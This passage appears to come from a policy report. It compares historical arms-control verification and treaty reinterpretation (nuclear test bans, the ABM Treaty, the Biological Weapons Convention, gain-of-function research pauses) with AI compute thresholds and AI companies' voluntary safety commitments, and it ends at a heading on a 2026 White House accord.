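The treaty's design helped delay its ratification for years. The US Senate would not consent to ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. But the exchange of geological data and calibration explosions that would have improved the measurements was not due to begin until the treaty was ratified. Meanwhile, the two governments observed the limit without being formal parties to the treaty.

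The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields directly, with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. But foreign technicians have to be at the site for every test they measure. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that, after a few calibration explosions, seismometers could measure yields equally well without the continuing foreign presence.

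In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites with both methods, and the Soviet Union disclosed the yields of five past tests. The new protocol gave each side the right to measure the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the joint experiments for ratification on 11 December 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) also reports that the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 changed attitudes to Soviet compliance.

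The end of the Cold War surely helped too, so the effect of the measurements is hard to isolate. The United States never used its new rights at a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had held its last test seven weeks before ratification. David Hafemeister, who had experience of this ratification and two others, concluded that technical questions become much less political if somebody presents them early. The threshold treaty illustrates the alternative, since its technical questions stayed open for sixteen years.

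### The comprehensive ban and its sensors

Testing had almost stopped before the comprehensive test ban treaty existed. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in January 1991, and the United States followed in October 1992. France joined them for three years, then held six more tests, the last in January 1996. China held its last test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. France and China both signed on the first day. So we can't credit the treaty with the fall from 57 tests in 1984 to almost none a decade later, but it may have helped keep the number down. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested, and none of them has signed the treaty.

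The treaty's monitoring system already works, though the treaty is not in force. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes an international network of about 300 stations that detect the waves from an explosion and sample the air for radioactive particles. He finds no known major failure of the system. On-site inspections, which could settle doubtful cases, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

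The smallest nuclear test that sensors can detect depends partly on whether the tester muffles the explosion. One researcher argued from radioactive traces that North Korea had secretly held two very small tests in April and May 2010. Seismologists at Columbia University used seismic records to rule out any explosion there larger than about one ton (0.001 kilotons), provided that the surrounding rock had carried the shock normally. Firing a bomb inside a huge underground cavity can weaken the seismic waves by a factor of up to 70, so that a 5-kiloton explosion looks like one of 0.07 kilotons, but such a cavity is difficult to dig in secret. Most experts whom the Office of Technology Assessment consulted in 1988 thought that stations inside the Soviet Union, along with strict treaty rules, could enforce a limit of about 5 kilotons even against a determined cheat. They were much less confident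 about limits below 1 or 2 kilotons.

Another worry was that ordinary blasting might overwhelm monitors with false alarms, because mines and quarries set off thousands of large explosions every year. But miners usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which makes much weaker waves than a single blast. Khalturin and colleagues found that monitors detect about a hundredth as many of these explosions as a simple calculation would predict.

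### What does "zero" forbid?

The 1996 treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The United States interprets the ban as a zero-yield standard, which prohibits any experiment that starts a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however brief the reaction or small the energy released. The standard allows subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting such a reaction, and the United States conducts them.

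Some experiments break the zero-yield standard by releasing nuclear energy equal to only a few kilograms of TNT. Since 2019 American officials have said that Russia has probably held tests that break this standard. In 2025 President Trump accused both Russia and China of testing, and both deny it. Sensors can't settle the matter, because an explosion of a few kilograms is hundreds of times smaller than the one-ton explosion that seismologists could rule out in North Korea. Under the 150-kiloton limit, the two sides agreed on the rule and argued about the measurements. They now argue about the rule and each other's honesty, because tests this close to zero often can't be measured from afar.

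Whether this matters depends on how useful such tiny tests are. The Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that every ban has some level below which monitoring fails, and that a country can still gain from the ban if violations below that level would bring little advantage. Someone who thinks tiny tests help a rival maintain or improve its warheads will see a zero-yield ban as one-sided restraint, while someone who thinks they achieve very little can accept the gap in monitoring.

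### Thirty years without entering into force

The comprehensive treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, or that anyone could verify the ban.

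A test ban serves American self-interest because the United States has held 1,030 tests and China 45, so a ban preserves an American lead in knowledge. *Experts* (Losey 2025), a Defense News article, reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. Because of the same gap, a country that acquired nuclear weapons late might see the ban as protecting those that acquired them early. India, which had tested once before 1996, refused to sign and tested again in 1998.

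Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), it did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States, since the first Trump administration had said that it would not seek ratification. Russia remains a signatory and still welcomes new parties. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty lapses if the state makes clear that it will not become a party. It is therefore debatable how far respect for international law alone would keep the United States from testing.

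On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was hard to interpret, because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant tests of the missiles that carry the warheads. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. Russia also threatened to resume testing.

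By September 2026 neither had reported a nuclear test explosion. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) puts the number of parties at 179, after Tonga ratified in July. Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification is required were still missing: Russia; the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. On the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted that it had yet to take effect. The major powers refrain from testing under voluntary moratoria, which any of them could end, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

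### What carries over to AI thresholds

A regulator that sets a compute threshold for AI faces a problem like the seismologists'. Two developers can get very different capabilities from the same amount of compute, just as two test sites produced different magnitudes from the same yield. The relation between compute and capabilities in one developer's past models may not hold for another's. Calibration could help here too, for instance if several developers and a public institute evaluated the same model and compared their results.

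The difference between scatter and bias also applies to tests of capability. Running an evaluation many times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but every score will still be too low if the evaluator never finds the right way to draw out what the model can do. Developers will probably go right up to a numerical limit when it suits them, as the Soviet Union did. This needn't be cheating, but it means that small errors of measurement will cause large disputes.

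The 1963 treaty banned only the more visible nuclear tests, and states moved their testing underground. A rule that covers only the release of AI models could similarly lead companies to use them internally instead.

Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion whether or not the tester cooperates. An AI evaluation looks from outside like any other work on a company's computers, so a foreign government can't tell remotely whether a developer has run one. Large training runs may be easier to notice because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, and Baker suggests building verification into the chips. This would show how much computing took place, but someone with access to the model would still have to provide the results of a capability test.

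AI also lacks an agreed unit. Both superpowers defined a kiloton as 10^12 calories of energy, though they may have differed slightly over which energy to count. No comparable unit exists for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and people will argue about what a threshold for that ability means as well as how to measure it. AI developers may also find it harder to stop than the nuclear powers did. By 1992 the United States had tested its warheads for 47 years and could manage without more explosions, whereas an AI company that stops training new models expects its rivals to overtake it within months.

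## How have limits been reinterpreted while still in force?

Reinterpretation suits a party that wants more freedom without being blamed for leaving an agreement. A government needs only a new legal opinion to reinterpret a treaty, whereas withdrawing usually requires formal notice, which frees its rivals too. The 1972 treaty on missile defence, the ban on biological weapons and American rules on risky virus research all left room for reinterpretation.

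### A new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. They reasoned that a country able to shoot down most of its enemy's missiles might risk striking first, and that the enemy would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Article V, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, forbade each side "to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based".

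In 1972, anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The ABM Treaty's negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job, so they added Agreed Statement D. If either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", the two governments would discuss "specific limitations" on them in a joint commission, which NTI identifies as the Standing Consultative Commission. The treaty does not directly state whether Article V's ban on testing applies to a laser in space, but for thirteen years both governments acted as if it did.

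The question became urgent after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983. This research programme on missile defence included work on lasers and particle beams that could operate in orbit. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* later described a still broader reading that would also allow deployment. The three readings have different consequences for a laser designed to shoot down missiles:

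| Reading | Testing it at a fixed site on land | Testing it in space | Deploying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (traditional) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden unless both sides amend the treaty |
| Broad (1985) | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless both sides amend the treaty |
| Broadest | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer read this list as exhaustive, so a laser was not an ABM system and Article V did not apply to it. He added that Agreed Statement D would be pointless if the articles already covered new technology. He also argued that Soviet negotiators had rejected a ban on future systems. If so, the narrow reading would hold the United States to a promise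 it could not enforce against Moscow.

Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Article II defines a system by what it does, and that the word "currently" introduces examples. They could also explain why the treaty needed Agreed Statement D. Article V lets each side develop a laser at a fixed site on land, so the negotiators had to settle what would happen before either side deployed one. Under the broad reading, the treaty would also oddly ban testing an ordinary interceptor in space but allow testing the technology most likely to work there.

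The evidence of how people understood the treaty in 1972 clearly favours the narrow reading, although both sides had respectable arguments about the wording. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, examined what Nixon administration officials had told senators before the Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2. He concluded that they had presented the testing ban as covering new technologies in space. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, had objected that it would prevent the United States from developing a space-based laser. Even Sofaer acknowledged in his 1987 study that some Nixon officials had implied that the narrow reading was correct, though he still thought the text and the negotiations supported the broad one.

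Supporters of the broad reading replied that a conversation between American officials and American senators cannot bind the Soviet Union. This is a reasonable point about international law, but Nunn was also making a constitutional argument. If one president can tell the Senate that a treaty means one thing and a later president can apply a different meaning, senators cannot know what they are approving. Frye (1986), in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*, recounts that senators from both parties spent many months getting the negotiating records from the administration, which had wanted them to accept the new reading without seeing the records.

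### How the broad reading failed

Objections began immediately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, the Soviet government called the American programme a potential violation, and many European members of NATO opposed the change. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that it would gut the treaty. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, though it still considered the broad one fully justified. As he pointed out, the narrow reading already allowed the tests that the administration had planned, so the concession did not require changing them.

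Officials made similar arguments in an internal memo that the State Department has since published. They concluded that the traditional reading was enough for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it in full. They doubted that the United States would gain from reading single sentences in isolation. They also wanted to preserve its complaint about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which would be hard to press if the United States read the treaty loosely for itself.

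The broad reading therefore mattered mainly for later tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that SDI had progressed faster than expected and that the narrow reading prevented scientists from building on their early results. Some supporters were frustrated with the broad reading too. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a study by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objects that it would permit testing but not deployment, when only deployment could protect Americans. People who held this view objected to the treaty itself, so no reading of Article V could fully satisfy them.

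Meanwhile the Soviet Union sought a stricter limit. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined its work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, which even the narrow reading did not clearly require. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

Congress then used its control over spending. In 1987 Nunn's committee added a restriction on SDI tests to the annual defence bill, and Republican senators held the bill up for months. The final law limited the money to tests that the Pentagon had already described to Congress, all of which fitted the narrow reading. In 1988 the Senate made its approval of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on the United States interpreting it as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. In 1993 the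 Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty.

The treaty also caused trouble in the 1990s because it limited defences against "strategic" missiles without defining the term. This time the two governments tried to settle the meaning together. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* quotes a 1995 joint presidential statement that allowed missile defences as long as they posed no realistic threat to the other side's strategic nuclear force. A joint statement takes longer to produce than a legal opinion, but it prevents either side from being surprised by the other's next test.

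By 2001 the narrow reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was hindering tests the Pentagon wanted to hold. In October Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several because they might have broken the treaty, including one in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty stopped his government from defending Americans against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, a threat the treaty's negotiators had not faced.

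Opponents of the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty warned that Russia would respond with more or better weapons. The day after the United States left, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal. But the response wasn't immediate or total, since the two governments had signed another treaty cutting their deployed warheads three weeks before the withdrawal.

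### Biological weapons and the permitted purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but defines much of the ban by purpose. Under Article I, a state may not develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

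The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention could hardly have banned the germs themselves, because doctors need them to develop vaccines. Whether an anthrax culture is legal therefore depends on what its owners intend to do with it. Defensive research makes the line harder to draw because it often requires the same work as an attack. Testing a mask or a detector, for example, requires producing a cloud of particles like the one an attacker would release. The convention sets no maximum quantities, and Article I does not mention research.

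The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, unlike the later ban on chemical weapons. States consult one another and share information voluntarily, with no formal process for verifying compliance (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official business was medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The programme came to light mainly through defectors, the first of them a senior scientist who left in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

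The Soviet programme plainly breached Article I, since no reading of it allows a country to prepare anthrax for use in war. The permitted purposes were only a cover story, which was plausible because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment.

Some secret American projects raised a real question of interpretation. In September 2001 journalists at the New York Times revealed three of them:

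- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs, without filling it with live agents.
- In Bacchus, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It produced a harmless relative of anthrax.
- In Jefferson, military intelligence planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, in order to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

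The government argued that nobody can defend against a weapon without knowing how it behaves. This argument is strongest for the anthrax strain, because Article I permits holding germs in suitable quantities for protective purposes. It is weaker for the bomblet, because the clause on weapons and means of delivery has no exception for protective work. Critics therefore argued that building one was illegal whatever the motive. Defenders could answer that the clause covers only equipment designed for hostile use, and that the CIA had designed its copy for study. But a country preparing for war could say the same about its prototypes. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the convention allowed the tests, and no international body ever ruled on the projects. The United States had also left them out of the yearly declarations on biological defence that members exchange.

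### The inspection protocol of 2001

Members of the convention had been negotiating a protocol on verification since 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and admit investigators when another member suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not save it.

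The reasons American officials gave for the refusal were in tension. They said inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, because weapons work needs little space and people can clean a fermenter before inspectors arrive. They also said the visits might reveal weaknesses in American biological defences and expose the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. Wasil and colleagues attribute the refusal to this concern about proprietary information.

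Supporters of the protocol, including most of America's allies, conceded that it would not catch every violation but argued that declarations and visits would still make cheating harder, since a government would have to keep a false story consistent for years. Critics also complained that American negotiators had asked for weaker inspections during the talks, then rejected the result as too weak.

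The American position was more consistent than it sounds, because the rejected protocol may have been an extreme case of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, both too weak to catch cheats and too revealing. The secret defensive projects would have made visits more awkward, though nobody has shown that they caused the rejection.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year. They never adopted the protocol. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might help sort shipping records or scientific papers, but someone would still have to judge what a laboratory's work was for.

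### Pauses on risky virus research

Gain-of-function research alters a germ in ways that can make it more infectious, more harmful or able to infect new species. Scientists do this to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines, but an altered virus could escape from a laboratory. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets.

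In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They extended it, then decided for themselves to end it in January 2013. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new policies the following month. The pause covered a few teams working on one virus, and most of the team leaders knew one another, so they could agree on its scope and notice if somebody broke it.

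The pause left open whether the work was worthwhile. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, argued that the work's benefits outweighed its risks because a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature. He also acknowledged that scientists had to address the public's concerns, even if the discussion delayed important experiments. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) objects that nobody had compared the risks and benefits before the experiments began and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. The second objection is partly unfair, since the research could help with vaccines or surveillance without predicting the next outbreak. But Fauci needed better evidence for his confidence, because a laboratory escape could harm people who had no say in the experiment.

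In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014) quotes Francis Collins, then director of NIH, who defended the research but said people needed to understand its risks better.

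The pause had two main exemptions. Scientists could still study naturally occurring viruses, unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. An agency could also exempt a project it considered urgent for public health or national security. Collins later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So nearly half the affected projects resumed while the pause was still in force. NIH was not necessarily lenient, because some of the MERS work aimed to produce mice that could catch the disease, which researchers needed for testing treatments.

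Whether the pause covered a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China depended on how NIH read a single phrase. In 2016 NIH staff warned EcoHealth Alliance, the American organisation that held the grant, that its plan to combine parts of different bat viruses might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that nobody expected the new viruses to be more dangerous to people, partly because the original bat virus was not known to have infected anyone. NIH accepted this and let the work continue, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

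*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, faults the NIH reviewers for relying on assumptions and avoiding deeper checks. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one combined virus became sicker than those infected with the original, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in that experiment were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The case still shows a weakness in the pause, because the pause's scope depended on what experts expected, and the funder that wanted the research decided which expectations were reasonable.

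NIH ended the pause in December 2017. A new policy required a government committee to review proposals likely to create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs made more dangerous that could spread widely and kill many people. By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Supporters could see this as evidence that such work was rare, while critics suspected that funders were not sending the committee proposals it should have reviewed.

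The Biden administration published broader rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the rules would send more studies to special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Universities had a year to prepare.

### The order of May 2025

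On 5 May 2025, one day before those rules were to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives a 120-day deadline, which expired on 2 September. Two weeks later, the American magazine Reason (2025) noted that no new policy had appeared and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research.

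The order still had immediate effects. In June NIH announced that it would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in certain countries, and suspend other work that met the definition. Treatment Action Group (2025), a health campaign group, reported that by late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and identified another 172 for possible suspension. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. NIH had flagged twelve of those under the part of the definition that covers making a germ resistant to treatment.

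The group objected that most of these studies used common techniques to find out how tuberculosis bacteria already resist drugs, and that some aimed to weaken the bacteria. It also cited a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had overruled agency experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe. The ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, protested against the suspensions in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations.

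NIH defended the longer list in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying that its staff had been told to identify every project that could fall under the definition and had wrongly removed some on their own judgment. Memoli's instruction covered only a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow. On this view, removing a doubtful project too early may allow a dangerous experiment, while keeping it on the list only causes a delay. But a delay of many months can end a project, because living samples, animals and trained staff all cost money to keep.

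The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, changing which species it infects, or helping it resist treatment. Federal funders may not support research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially result in" one of them, with the same possible consequences, needs review by an independent body.

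The boundary between a banned experiment and a permitted one therefore depends on a forecast. If a team planned to grow a virus in a new kind of animal and experts put the chance of a dangerous change at 30%, a funder would probably call that a substantial risk and refuse to fund it. At 3%, the project might go to the review body, and at 0.01% it might go ahead without review. The policy gives no figures, so these are invented. It describes a potential outcome as one with a "non-trivial likelihood", and careful scientists could easily disagree about whether 1% is trivial.

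Scientists first classify their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those declared harmless each year. A researcher or institution that makes a false declaration can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A laboratory that receives $2 million a year could lose $10 million, so it has a strong reason to declare doubtful work or avoid it.

The policy does not ban privately funded experiments, though institutions that also receive federal money must report them and an official group will consider further rules. It also permits purely computational work, including designing new germs with software, unless a country or organisation on a government list of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create the germ. AI systems that make germs easier to design could therefore lead to more dangerous designs without anyone breaking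 the policy. The White House has promised to monitor this.

Supporters of oversight disagreed about the policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and preferred reviewing uncertain cases to trying to list every danger. The ASM (2026) supported careful oversight but warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

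NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had flagged in 2025 would remain paused until it set its own requirements. The government's timetable allowed until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. For some projects, a suspension that NIH had called temporary would therefore last well over a year without a final decision on whether they were dangerous.

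### Which gaps can better wording close?

Better drafting could have prevented much of the ABM dispute. Negotiators can't list technologies that nobody has invented, but they can decide in advance how a treaty will treat them. A sentence applying Article V to any system able to intercept a strategic missile, whatever its technology, would have removed the basis for the broad reading, though it might have made the treaty harder to negotiate if the Soviet Union really did object. Drafters of AI laws face the same choice. California's SB 53 doesn't count computing power spent while a model is in use, so a developer that improves a model mainly by increasing that computing power benefits from the gap until lawmakers change the law.

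A permitted purpose is much harder to define precisely. Adding the phrase "genuinely defensive" to the biological weapons ban would only start an argument about what "genuinely" means. Other states need to see the work, and perhaps the plans for using it, before they can judge its purpose. The same difficulty would arise if an AI developer trained a model to break into computers to test the developer's own defences, because an attacker could use the finished model just as well.

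RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which experiments fall under the new ban. Published examples would help scientists predict decisions and make it harder for officials to change the ban's meaning quietly. But precise criteria also help people design experiments that fall just outside them, and the 2026 policy replaced a list-based approach with a risk-based one. A vague scope can work for or against the researchers it limits. NIH read its rules narrowly in 2016, when it let the Wuhan work proceed, and broadly in 2025, when it suspended studies that its own experts thought safe.

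Whether a new reading survives therefore depends largely on who can challenge it. The Senate defeated the broad reading of the ABM Treaty because senators had a record of the original explanation, obtained the secret negotiating documents and controlled the money for the tests. The biological weapons ban had no body that could examine the secret American germ projects and rule on them for all its members. NIH decided which virus projects its own funding pause covered, so a scientist or member of the public who disagreed had nobody independent to appeal to.

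## Have AI developers kept their promises to governments?

AI developers have kept some of their promises to governments, but outsiders can't judge many of the others because the pledges rarely required proof. Developers have made four main pledges since 2023:

| Pledge | Who made it | Main promises | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 15 companies by September 2023, and Apple in 2024 | Test models, share information about risks, protect model weights, report publicly | None |
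| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if safeguards can't keep risks below its thresholds | None beyond what the companies publish |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six US companies | Set up four layers of control and audit | An auditor that each company hires |
| Paris call, November 2026 | At least nine companies and six governments | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, share warnings | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

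### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more companies that September. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

The commitments applied only to some models. The July text covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model since, but if it means the day of release, they don't cover a new model that only matches the best of its developer's rivals. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

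*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) was the first comprehensive check. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the pledge. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had satisfied each indicator, which required 480 judgments.

| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 3 |
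| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 |
| Study risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 |

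The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four indicators). Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of December 2024.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about 8 of the 15 points available to them.

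A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well but not publish how, since a description could help thieves. The commitment to protect weights also made little sense for some signatories, which mostly don't develop models. A zero on any of the seven indicators for public reporting is much closer to a breach.

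However, secrecy about security explains little of the low average, which would rise only from 53% to about 57% without the three indicators on model weights.

The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers gave a point when the company had published adequate evidence, and they did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis that might have contradicted it. Every indicator counts equally, so the three on society's greatest challenges and public education are worth as much as the three on model weights, and a company could score 90% without showing that it protects its weights at all.

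The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. The two patterns are hard to separate because the forum's six members were also six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Those six may have scored well because they had more time, because they were large, or because they already did most of what they promised. Downs and colleagues' warning about shallow treaties applies here, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge.

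The study covers none of the models or policies that companies released in 2025 and 2026. The AI Safety Index is a later scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight developers, and the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. These grades can't show whether compliance has improved since 2024, because the experts judged safety practices in general, whether or not a company had promised them.

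### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments, made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, went further on dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

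This is the only one of the four pledges that includes a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets a very high one may never have to stop anything. The promise also makes no exception for competition. Since April 2025, however, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to a rival. The framework permits this only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise meaningfully, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

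The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had reportedly not done so. This count is generous in one way, because a company passes by publishing any framework, even one that is vague or that it ignores.

Zhang and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has required some companies to publish a framework since it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law doesn't cover signatories that earn too little or train models that are too small. Some of the eight may have published a framework since November 2025, so the count is probably a better guide to how companies treated the deadline than to where they stand now.

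The companies had also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing safety results. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the first release experimental and said it was honouring its pledge. The public could already use the model, so the label did little to reduce the need for safety information. But the Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a new model, and no official body was responsible for settling the dispute.

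### The White House Accord of September 2026

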